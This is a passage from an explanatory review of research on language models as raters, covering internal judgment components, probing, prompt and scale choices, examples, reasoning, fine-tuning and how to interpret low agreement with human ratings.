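If the shared part evaluates items, disabling it should ruin the ratings without affecting other abilities. The researchers replaced the activations on its connections, one connection after another, with activations from items that had the opposite answer. Ratings stayed accurate at first, then collapsed on every task they tested. On MNLI, replacing the activations on just one connection often reduced accuracy. Yes-or-no answers stayed accurate through more replacements than ratings did.

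To test other abilities, they set the output of all the shared components to zero and gave the models exam questions. As a control, they disabled equally large random sets of other components.

| Model | Clinical knowledge, intact | Shared part disabled | Random parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
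| Qwen2.5 14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared part specialises in judgment in every model except Gemma 3 12B, because disabling it did less harm than disabling random parts. This standard is lenient, since Qwen2.5 7B met it despite losing 30 points on clinical knowledge and falling from 56% to 25% on abstract algebra, the level of guessing among four options. The random parts could also include early layers, which all later layers depend on, so disabling them may have been unusually harmful. The evidence for specialisation is convincing for Qwen2.5 14B, which kept nearly all its knowledge when the shared part was disabled. In Gemma 3 27B, disabling random parts did no harm either, so the comparison provides little evidence about that model.

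### Moving a judgment from one format to another

The most direct test transferred the activity of the shared part between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded this activity while a model was giving a good item a high rating. They then inserted it while the same model was answering the question with fixed answers about a bad item, where its answer would otherwise have been negative. If the activity carries a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, the answer should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on MNLI. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed this way. A dagger marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

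| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0† | 91.7† | 14.9 | 0.0 | 25.0† |
| MNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| STS-B | 100.0 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 96.8 | no result |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 7.7† | 5.3† | 22.2† |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the transfer changed at least 99% of the verdicts on MNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. The average probability of the positive answer rose from 3% or less to at least 86% on each. The model always answered in the words of the new format and never wrote "5", so the transfer had not just carried over the old answer.

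The transfers could have produced these results without carrying over a judgment. The shared part includes components that process the text of the item, so the transfer may have replaced the bad item with the good one before the model had evaluated either. The model would then have judged the good item from scratch in the new format. All the transfers also went from a high rating to a positive answer, so a transfer that just made the model more inclined to say "Yes" would have produced the same changes. Inserting the activity from a low rating would be one way to check for this.

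#### Why did most of the transfers fail?

Gemma 3 27B changed its verdict in 96.8% of cases on STS-B but 0.7% on MNLI. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts that produce the answer. MNLI has three labels, and this model's late components support them fairly evenly. The strongest label gets 2.7 times as much support as the weakest, compared with 19 times on STS-B. A positive signal would therefore clearly favor one answer on STS-B but not on MNLI. On reviews and responses, transfers worked less often in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that the parts that produce the answer become more selective as models grow. The Gemma models add little support for this, because these transfers rarely worked in either.

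The number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 7B had no difficulty with MNLI's three labels, and Gemma 3 27B never changed its verdict on CoLA, which has the same two answers as STS-B.

Feldhus and colleagues mention a rival explanation for failed transfers, which is that the activity of the shared part may itself depend on the answer format. The same components would then contribute to both kinds of answer but represent the judgment differently in each, so there would be no single judgment for the answering parts to distort.

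Against this reading, they point out that a judgment can transfer from one task to another. They averaged the difference between the activations for good and bad items on one task and added it to the activations on another. Adding the difference from grammar ratings raised Gemma 3 27B's average rating on MNLI from 3.36 to 4.94, and all five models showed increases between some pairs of tasks. But both tasks used ratings from 1 to 5, so this shows that the representation is shared across topics and doesn't test whether it is shared across formats.

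When the researchers took the difference from yes-or-no answers and added it to ratings of the same kind of item, the ratings didn't rise. Gemma 3 27B's average rating on STS-B went from 3.71 to 3.70, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 2.86 to 2.08. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute this to the answering parts. However, in a control on Gemma 3 12B, the difference taken from yes-or-no answers raised ratings no more than random changes of the same size did. That result would also be expected if the two formats didn't share a representation of the judgment.

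Transferring the whole activity of the shared part from yes-or-no answers to ratings gave mixed results. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations of model and task, but the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs in all but two combinations. Nearly every transfer in the other direction had worked in Qwen2.5 7B, yet its most probable rating reached 4 or 5 in at most 6.4% of pairs on any task, and its grammar ratings fell. The researchers had predicted that five competing numbers would make a clear change unlikely. The rival reading predicts much the same, so these experiments don't decide between the two.

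If the parts of a model that produce its answer distort a stable judgment, the model's score in its worst format underestimates how well it can judge, and a better readout can correct this. But if the judgment itself changes with the format, agreement with human ratings in one format is weaker evidence of how well the model would judge in another.

### How much better is the internal judgment?

Feldhus and colleagues also built a readout that needs no human ratings, which avoids the main objection to probes. They searched the activations of one attention head for the direction that best reproduces the model's own choice of rating, and used an item's position along that direction as its score. On three tasks, they measured the rank correlation between these scores and human labels, and compared it with the correlations for the written rating, the weighted rating and a probe trained on human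 labels.

For Llama 3.1 8B on STS-B, the correlation was 0.71 for the written rating, 0.77 for the weighted rating, 0.82 for the readout without human labels and 0.89 for the trained probe. This is consistent with the model having a judgment that its answer only partly conveys. But across five models and three tasks, the readout without labels beat the written rating in only 8 of 15 cases and the weighted rating in only 2, both with Llama. For the other four models, this readout found no more of the judgment than the token probabilities already contained.

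### Does the same hold for small and base models?

The models in the transfer experiments were all trained to follow instructions and had at least 7 billion parameters. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models, down to Qwen3 0.6B. The models rated solutions to maths and science problems from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as logic and factual accuracy. The researchers trained probes to predict the scores that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had given the same solutions.

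The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the rater finds. With five equally common ratings, random guessing gets about 20%. Qwen3 0.6B's written ratings averaged 18% across the criteria and three sets of problems, and its probes averaged 52%. From its written ratings alone, the model would appear unable to judge the solutions.

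As a control, Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older text model, on the same scores. It did far worse than the probes, but this is weak evidence that the labels alone can't teach a model the task. RoBERTa probably failed to learn from so few examples, usually under 100 per score. Its F1 score was below 12% in 11 of 15 tests, close to the 7% it would get by giving every solution the same score.

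The choice of layer can also inflate a probe's score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which probes a 1.7-billion-parameter model for a different purpose, warns that picking the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe even if the activations contain no useful signal. This effect matters for differences of a couple of points but is unlikely to explain a difference of 34.

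As a harder test, Li and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3 1.7B on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. Their average F1 score was 16%, compared with 52% when the training and test problems came from the same set. The model's written ratings averaged 20%. Scores for probes that only had to separate high ratings from low ones also fell, from 72–93% to 24–63%. If the model had a general representation of whether a solution is logical, the same probe should work on different sets of problems. The probes had apparently relied on signs of quality that were specific to one set, or on the way DeepSeek-V3 scored it.

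None of these experiments included base models, and the same probing method might not work on them. The probes read activations at the end of a rating prompt or averaged over all of it, but a base model that is about to continue the prompt with another question may never compute a rating there. A probe could then find nothing, even if the model would distinguish the items well in a task that only required predicting text.

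## Which aids to following instructions also improve the ratings?

Probing can look for judgment that a model's ratings don't show, but it requires access to the model's activations. A simpler test is to give the model an aid to following the instructions and see whether its ratings agree better with people's. If they do, and the aid contains no information about the right ratings, some of the earlier disagreement came from failing to follow the instructions. If the aid does contain such information, the model may just have learned from it how people rate.

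| Aid | What it can fix | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the output | Writing an allowed answer | Nothing |
| Rewording the instructions | Recognising the request, finding the criterion | Nothing, unless the new wording says more about the criterion |
| Changing the scale | Mapping the judgment to the scale | Nothing |
| Adding rated examples | Every step except judging | How people rate items like these |
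| Reasoning before the rating | Every step except writing the answer | Nothing from outside, but it can improve the judgment itself |
| Fine-tuning on ratings | Any step | The ratings themselves, including the habits of whoever gave them |

An aid that makes no difference is harder to interpret, because the model may judge poorly or the aid may have addressed a step that was already working.

### Restricting the output to the scale

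In constrained decoding, the software that picks each token ignores all tokens that would break the required format. For a rating from 1 to 5, it keeps only the probabilities of the five numbers and divides each by their sum:

restricted p(k) = p(k) / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

The table gives invented probabilities for a base model that is about to continue the prompt with another question, such as "How concrete is the word honesty?"

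| Next token | "justice" | "blackbird" | "justice", restricted | "blackbird", restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How" | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |
| "1" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| "3" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "5" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Other words | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | – |

The restriction raises the share of valid ratings from less than 10% to 100%, but the most probable rating is 3 for both words. Dividing by the sum doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two ratings, so if "3" was the most probable number for every item before the restriction, it remains so. This would explain why many of the models Ivanova and colleagues tested gave every scenario the same number, although all their ratings were valid. A probability-weighted rating would separate the two words slightly (2.78 and 3.22), but that difference existed before the restriction.

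*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for structured output, points out that constrained decoding should not lower quality in principle, because it only removes invalid tokens. It also gives a hypothetical exception, in which a model about to write "89,000" in a format that forbids commas might continue with another digit and produce "890000". Similarly, on a scale from 0 to 100 that allows only whole numbers, a model about to rate a very poor essay "7.5" could produce "75".

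*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that the method does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. This holds for accuracy, since an evaluator would usually count an invalid answer as wrong anyway, but it may not hold for a correlation calculated only from the valid ratings. The method replaces invalid answers with valid ratings, which hides the failures, and if the new ratings are unrelated to the items, the correlation falls.

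Some of any gain in accuracy is also luck, since even random labels in place of invalid outputs would match some of the human ratings. Only matches beyond the number expected by chance are evidence that the model could judge the items it had failed to rate.

### Asking for a number and nothing else

Evaluators who can't control the software often restrict the output in the prompt instead. Chiang and Lee's *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether this affects the ratings. ChatGPT rated news summaries and replies in conversations on four criteria each. The descriptions of the task and criteria stayed the same, but the prompt ended by asking for only a score, an answer to an open question such as how coherent the text was, a rating followed by an explanation, or an analysis followed by a rating. For each item, Chiang and Lee averaged the ratings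 from 20 responses.

The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four criteria.

| Request | News summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Open question | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

None of the four requests included people's ratings of the texts, so the way the researchers asked at least partly explains why ChatGPT agreed less with people when it had to give only a score.

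It is less clear why the open question helped. Chiang and Lee expected ChatGPT to explain its ratings when it was free to, but it mostly replied with only a number, as it did when told to. The open question also repeated the scale and stated which end was low, which may have made it easier to map a judgment to a number. An explanation also can't have influenced a rating that came before it, because a language model produces text in order. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easier to defend.

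Another possibility is that the score-only request made the 20 ratings of a text too similar. Averaging helps to separate texts only if the individual ratings vary. Consistent with this, when Chiang and Lee made the sampling less random, the correlations fell sharply for a score-only prompt but hardly changed for the two prompts that asked for reasons. If this is the cause, the other prompts didn't improve ChatGPT's judgment but let the average rating reflect more of it.

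Chiang and Lee tested only ChatGPT. They had also tried the tuned version of Falcon-40B, but left it out because it couldn't follow the instructions well. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the models that most need help following instructions.

### Shorter or more detailed instructions

*Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* first gave GPT-4o the 363 words of instructions that human participants had received for rating concreteness. These were too long to repeat for each of more than 60,000 expressions. The study also tried asking GPT-4o which of two expressions was more concrete. A prompt of a few sentences, with three sample words for each end of the scale, worked best.

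These were pilot tests on small samples, so they don't show how much the length mattered. Other changes made little difference. Reversing the scale for positive and negative feelings from 1–9 to 9–1 lowered the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.02. But GPT-4o was a strong model and may have had little trouble with any version. The researchers consider its correlation of 0.8 for concreteness close to the maximum, because the human ratings had a reliability of 0.84. Under the usual assumptions, however, a model that made no errors could reach √0.84, or about 0.92, so there was still some room for improvement.

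More detailed instructions don't reliably improve the ratings. The G-Eval method has a model write evaluation steps, then adds them to the prompt. In Chiang and Lee's tests, these steps raised ChatGPT's correlations with human ratings on three of the four criteria for summaries and lowered the correlation on the fourth, fluency. For conversations, they made no significant difference on three criteria and clearly reduced agreement on the fourth. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrase the instructions.

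Self-written criteria may help more when a judge has to make many comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare six answers to the same question in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two verdicts didn't match. When a model first wrote one set of criteria for the question and used it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%. Since these criteria contained no outside information, the model had probably been applying different standards to different pairs. But the measure uses no human ratings, so a judge could become more consistent without agreeing more with people.

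### A different scale

If a model judges well but has trouble turning its judgment into a score, a different scale might help. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate 150 items, including summaries, answers and pairs of sentences. Everyone rated every item on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which also falls if one rater gives consistently higher scores than another.

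| Scale | All six models | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.596 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.592 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.643 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale. The correlation between model and human ratings is only 0.013 higher on that scale than on the 0–100 scale, and each correlation, computed from 150 items, has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop on the 0–10 scale is larger, but this may be partly because people also agreed with each other least on that scale. An evaluator who changes the scale for both models and people can't attribute the difference in agreement to the models alone.

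Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, agreed most with people on the 0–100 scale, but still less than GPT-4o did on its worst scale. The choice among these scales therefore can't explain the difference between the two models.

When Mistral rated how similar two sentences were, its scores on the three scales agreed closely (0.94). When it rated answers to open questions, agreement fell to 0.48, compared with 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. Mistral could evidently use all three scales when the criterion was clear, so its unstable ratings of open answers are more likely to come from an unclear criterion or weak judgment than from difficulty using the scales. Some of the instability may also be chance, since the researchers sampled the ratings with a fair amount of randomness.

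### Adding examples

Examples show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, which should help base models in particular, because they continue patterns in text. But an example with a rating also shows what people consider a high or low score. The six sample words in the concreteness prompt carry very little of this information, and the researchers found that adding them improved the correlations only slightly.

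In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used fuller examples. They tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so one that always picked the first response would score 50%. In one version, the prompt contained seven pairs with the correct choices. In another, it contained a rubric written for that type of task. In a third, the model could "think" by writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

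| Model and aid | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6B**, no aid | 64% | 45% | 48% | 52% |
| Seven examples | 68% | 48% | 58% | 51% |
| Rubric | 71% | 45% | 44% | 52% |
| Thinking | 83% | 47% | 48% | 70% |
| **1.7B**, no aid | 86% | 47% | 72% | 66% |
| Seven examples | 89% | 52% | 80% | 66% |
| Rubric | 87% | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| Thinking | 93% | 60% | 72% | 87% |
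| **4B**, no aid | 95% | 60% | 84% | 77% |
| Seven examples | 94% | 69% | 92% | 79% |
| Rubric | 93% | 69% | 95% | 79% |
| Thinking | 96% | 79% | 88% | 96% |

The examples helped most with safety, by 7 to 10 points, and hardly at all with reasoning. The models probably learned from them which response counts as better in safety cases, for instance that a refusal can be the right answer. If the examples had mainly clarified the task or the form of the answer, all four columns should have improved, because the task was the same in each.

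The results with the safety rubric support the same conclusion. The rubric described what a good refusal contains and warned against refusing harmless requests. The two larger models gained 11 to 13 points with it, so their earlier errors came at least partly from not having been given the criterion. The smallest model lost 4 points, perhaps because it couldn't apply the rubric or because it couldn't distinguish the responses by any criterion.

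Examples can also make a model's judgments less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) added two to four examples to a prompt for choosing between responses. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64% to 71%, but GPT-4's fell from 76% to 65%. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that examples generally make judges less accurate.

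An evaluator could shuffle the ratings among the examples to find out whether a gain comes from the examples' form or from their ratings. The shuffled examples would still show the scale and the answer format, but would no longer show which items people rate highly. Any gain that remains would come from better instruction-following.

### Letting the model reason first

Thinking gave the Qwen models their largest gains, about 10 points on average for each size. It also needed less computation than adding seven examples, because the examples made every prompt several times longer.

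Following the instructions better probably explains little of the gain in the reasoning column. Those items are mostly maths and programming problems, and working through a problem improves the judgment itself, because the model is more likely to identify the right solution. The smallest model's gain in ordinary chat, from 64% to 83%, could come from better judgment or from following the instructions better.

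This gain helps to interpret the smallest model's failures. With thinking enabled, it chose the better response in 83% of ordinary chat cases, so it could recognise the request and give a usable verdict. With the same instructions, it scored 47% on the hard cases, where the differences are subtler, so trouble with the answer format probably doesn't explain that score. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum of capacity. This conclusion is less secure for safety, where the same model rose to 58% with seven examples. It could evidently make some of those distinctions once examples showed what to look for.

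Thinking also made verdicts more stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the 4B model kept its choice in 83% of cases without thinking and 91% with it. Part of this gain may come from a weaker preference for one position, which would be an improvement in following the instructions. But a model that detects a clear difference between two responses is also less likely to choose based on their order.

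Thinking before rating seems to help larger models less. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated how serious the failures in AI coding sessions were. Turning on thinking raised the small models' rank correlation with the reference ratings by 0.06 to 0.09, but left the strongest models nearly unchanged. Apollo Research suggests that every model already had to write a detailed, structured rationale, which may have provided most of the benefit of thinking. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small models wrote the same kind of rationale and still gained. The reference ratings came from a group of models, so the gain shows closer agreement with other models, not with people.

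### Fine-tuning on ratings

Unlike the other aids, fine-tuning gives the model human ratings to learn from. Conde and colleagues used it to raise the Spearman correlation with human ratings of word familiarity from 0.8 to 0.9. This improvement is useful to a researcher who needs familiarity norms, but it doesn't show that the untuned model had misunderstood the instructions. The tuned model could have learned how people rate words without understanding the instructions any better.

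A tuned model can also learn the habits of one group of raters. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* compares GPT-4o with a GPT-3 model that other researchers had tuned on arousal ratings, which measure how exciting a word is.

| Human arousal ratings | Tuned GPT-3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The set used for tuning | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| A second set | 0.60 | 0.56 |
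| A third set | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The human ratings used for tuning had correlations of only 0.61 and 0.68 with the other two sets of human ratings. The tuned model's ratings therefore matched the tuning set far more closely than other people's ratings did. The model must have learned something specific to that set, and may have memorized some of the words.

#### Gains in consistency

Fine-tuned judges of machine-written text often do better than the models they come from. Feng and colleagues tested six such judges on sets of six similar answers, all written by the same model. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs, so lower is better.

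| Original model | Before tuning | Tuned judge | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | M-Prometheus 3B | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | JudgeLRM 3B | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | M-Prometheus 7B | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | JudgeLRM 7B | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.5% | Prometheus 7B v2 | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | Skywork-Critic 8B | 44.0% |

Five of the six fine-tuned judges became more consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute the exception, JudgeLRM 3B, to flawed human preferences in its training data, which a small model may copy more readily. Among thirteen general-purpose models, those that were more consistent on the same test also tended to be more accurate on two other benchmarks. That makes the gains encouraging, but none of the thirteen was a fine-tuned judge, so the pattern may not hold for the six. Also, a judge that always applies the same learned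 standard would be consistent even if the prompt specified a different one.

#### Judges that stop responding to the prompt

Huang and colleagues found signs of this in four earlier judges. Prometheus 13B, trained to grade one response at a time, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test, ahead of GPT-4's 0.74. When the prompt asked it to choose the better of two responses, it was right only 25% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4. Its accuracy rose to 54% when the researchers had it grade each response separately and then compared the grades. The form of the request therefore accounted for at least 29 points of Prometheus's shortfall, but not all of it.

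Two other judges, JudgeLM and PandaLM, did not follow an instruction to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict and kept answering in the format they had learned.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the judges responded to the criterion by replacing the general prompt with one that asked about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. Auto-J spotted toxic messages with 87.4% accuracy using the specific prompt and 87.7% using the general one. Prometheus did slightly worse with the specific prompts. The researchers conclude that both models had lost the ability to understand instructions in general. But when Auto-J had to choose the safer of two responses, the specific prompt raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%, which contradicts their conclusion because it means Auto-J was still using at least some of the prompt.

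DeBERTa, a much smaller model that only sorts texts into classes, reached 81% on JudgeLM's test after training on the same data as JudgeLM, which reached 82%. Because DeBERTa can't follow written instructions, high agreement on a test that resembles the training data is no evidence that a judge has followed the prompt.

Huang and colleagues compared the tuned judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not with the same models before tuning, so the models may have responded poorly to specific criteria even before they were tuned. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Multi-Crit*, using judges that assess responses about images. They collected pairs of responses in which people preferred one response on one criterion and the other on a different criterion, for example because the more creative description contained a mistake. They then asked each judge about one criterion at a time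 and checked whether its preference ever changed with the criterion.

For descriptions and other open tasks, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed its preference in 36% of such cases, while UnifiedReward 7B, a judge tuned from it, did so in only 17%. For reasoning tasks, the rate fell from 66% to 22%. Some of the untuned model's changes may have been random, since a judge that guessed would change its preference at least half the time. Tuning made the model much less responsive to the question, although its average accuracy on single criteria rose slightly in both kinds of task.

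This doesn't always happen. R1-Reward, tuned from the same Qwen model, changed its preference more often than the original on open tasks (46%) and slightly less often on reasoning tasks (62%). Xiong and colleagues attribute the problem to training with a single overall preference per pair, which doesn't teach a model to distinguish between criteria.

Even when the criterion stays the same, a tuned judge may depend on features of its training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that all the judges it tested did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found larger drops among judges tuned to identify the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from about 50% to nearly 100%. But when the researchers altered the records without changing the correct answer, the tuned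 judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy, while the untuned 8B model lost 4.5.

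## When does a low score show poor judgment?

The meaning of a low correlation with human ratings depends on the purpose of the ratings. A school that needs essays marked can count a failure to follow instructions against the model, but a linguist studying what models know about words can't treat that failure as a lack of knowledge.

### Choosing a rater or making a claim about knowledge

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a complete set-up, including the model, the rubric, the parser and the software that picks the tokens, so changing any of these creates a different judge. If more than 1% of a set-up's outputs are invalid, they put it on hold. They then check separately that it doesn't prefer one of two identical texts, and that it picks the better of two different answers often enough. An invalid output counts as a failure to pick.

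In an early test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss picked the better answer in 98% of cases, but Usami and colleagues excluded it because it exceeded the limit on invalid outputs. In a later test, Qwen2.5-32B passed with a neutral prompt, picking the better answer in 82% of 102 cases, but failed with a stricter one, picking it in 59%. On this view, whether Qwen2.5-32B is a good judge depends on the prompt.

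One objection to these checks is that a school could reject a good model over something a programmer can fix in an afternoon. Usami and colleagues accept that failing the checks doesn't prove a defect, and the school can repair the set-up and test it again. A harder objection is that a model can also score well while ignoring instructions. This will matter once the school changes its rubric, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask how the model arrived at them.

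In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf defend the linguist's position. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and criticise the assumption that failing a test always shows incompetence. They describe a comparison in which people received instructions, training and feedback before a test on nested sentences, while the models received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Test conditions can also favour models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) found that people who couldn't reread a statement after seeing the question did worse than GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-Chat.

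This position risks letting a model's defenders excuse any failure by saying that the conditions weren't ideal. To limit this, Millière and Rathkopf propose that a difficulty is separate from the competence if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. This test is hard to apply without knowing how the model works. In one dispute they discuss, models could solve puzzles with strings of letters but did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which models do badly. The puzzle scores alone fit both explanations.

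In a rating task, following the answer format is clearly separate from the ability being tested, but using the right criterion may be part of that ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, warns that one failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent and that one success doesn't prove that it is present. Anyone who attributes a low score to the instructions should therefore find a version of the task on which the model does better, without hints about the right ratings. Until someone does, the low score could reflect either poor judgment or a failure to follow the instructions.

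It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about what a model knows from its ratings, as the word "lemon" shows. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the questions from two large studies of word ratings and asked them to answer only with a number. The models agreed with people less on taste, smell and the other senses than on properties such as concreteness. Conde and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models have no body. On a scale from 0 to 5, people gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 for taste, while Gemma-2-9B's probability-weighted rating was 0.01.

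The prompt asked to what extent "you" experience the word by tasting. A model that takes this literally should answer 0 for every word, because it tastes nothing. GPT-4o can't taste either, but its rating was 4.49, so a model can evidently learn from its training data that lemons taste strong. An evaluator could ask Gemma how strongly *people* experience a lemon by tasting it. If the rating rose to 4 or 5, the original answer would be weak evidence about the effects of having no body.

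### What splitting the variance can't separate

Another approach is to compare many models with one another and split their ratings into parts. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff collected about 74.9 million ratings from ten instruction-tuned models, covering more than 100,000 words and 14 properties. Each model rated each word five times. They described each rating as a sum:

y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

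Here μ is the overall average, and τ, the consensus effect, is how far the models as a group rate a word above or below that average. The bias β is a model's tendency to rate all words higher or lower. The idiosyncrasy ι is its tendency to rate a particular word higher or lower than the consensus and its bias would predict, and ε is the noise between repeated ratings.

On average, the consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, with bias and noise making up the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for valence (how positive a word is) to 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association. Chance can't explain this idiosyncrasy, because Kriegmair and Wulff ran the same analysis on data simulated without any and found less than 0.033%. They conclude that models differ in how they evaluate particular words, as well as in their general response habits.

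The researchers dealt thoroughly with visible failures. If a number was off the scale, they repeated the prompt with a reminder of the allowed range. If an answer was unreadable, they resubmitted the prompt unchanged, then tried again with slightly more random sampling. After a refusal, they added either a scientific justification or an instruction to play a role. After these retries, fewer than 3% of the ratings were missing or invalid for any property, and fewer than 0.5% on average. These rates therefore don't show how often the models followed the instructions at the first attempt.

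Silent failures are a greater problem, because the equation counts some of them as idiosyncrasy. Suppose a model answers 5 for every word. Its ratings don't change when τ changes, so its idiosyncrasy ι must equal −τ to cancel the consensus. If τ is the consensus of models that read a reversed scale correctly, a model that reads it in the usual direction has an idiosyncrasy of −2τ.

The arousal prompt used such a scale, on which 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm. Kriegmair and Wulff later subtracted every rating from 10 so that high numbers meant excited. Suppose the average word scores 5 after this conversion and the consensus for "panic" is 8, so τ is 3. A model that follows the instructions writes 2, which becomes 8, but a model that assumes high numbers mean excited writes 8, which becomes 2. That is 6 points below the consensus, or −2τ.

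More generally, if a model's average rating rises by k points whenever the consensus rises by one, then ι = (k − 1)τ.

| What the model does | k | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the consensus | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees but uses half the range | 0.5 | −0.5τ |
| Gives every word the same number without considering it | 0 | −τ |
| Considers each word, sees no difference and answers 5 | 0 | −τ |
| Picks numbers at random | 0 | −τ, with a lot of noise |
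| Reads a reversed scale in the usual direction | −1 | −2τ |

Two of these models give every word the same number, one because it ignores the task and the other because it judges badly, but the equation treats them identically. Even one failing model can have a large effect. If ten models judged the words identically but one of them read the scale backwards, 36% of the variance that should count as consensus would be counted as idiosyncrasy.

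A misread scale is therefore a possible source of the 22.6% for arousal, but nobody has shown that it happened. It can't be a general explanation, because gender association had even more idiosyncrasy without a reversed scale. Models may simply disagree about which words are exciting. The sign of each model's correlation with the human arousal ratings would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that consistently reversed the scale should have a clearly negative correlation.

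Kriegmair and Wulff also found that a model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on other properties than from other models' deviations. This supports the idea that each model has a stable character, but a model that used only half of every scale could produce the same pattern. An evaluator could test this by plotting each model's idiosyncrasy against τ and removing any linear trend. The remaining idiosyncrasy can't come from constant answers, a narrow range or a reversed scale, though it could still come from applying the wrong criterion.

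### Reliability and the quality of the judge

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues apply it to model raters. The probability that a judge gives a text a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

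where θ is the quality of the text, b is the threshold for score k, and a is how sharply the judge distinguishes texts near that threshold. If a is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, a text with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text with a quality of 0 has a 27% chance.

Choi and colleagues gave seven models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They measured how much the results varied between versions, and also calculated a reliability:

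reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + estimation error)

If the results depend on the wording but reliability is above 0.7, they blame sensitivity to the prompt. If reliability is lower, they blame "fundamental model limitations". This amounts to a rule for deciding when a low score shows poor judgment.

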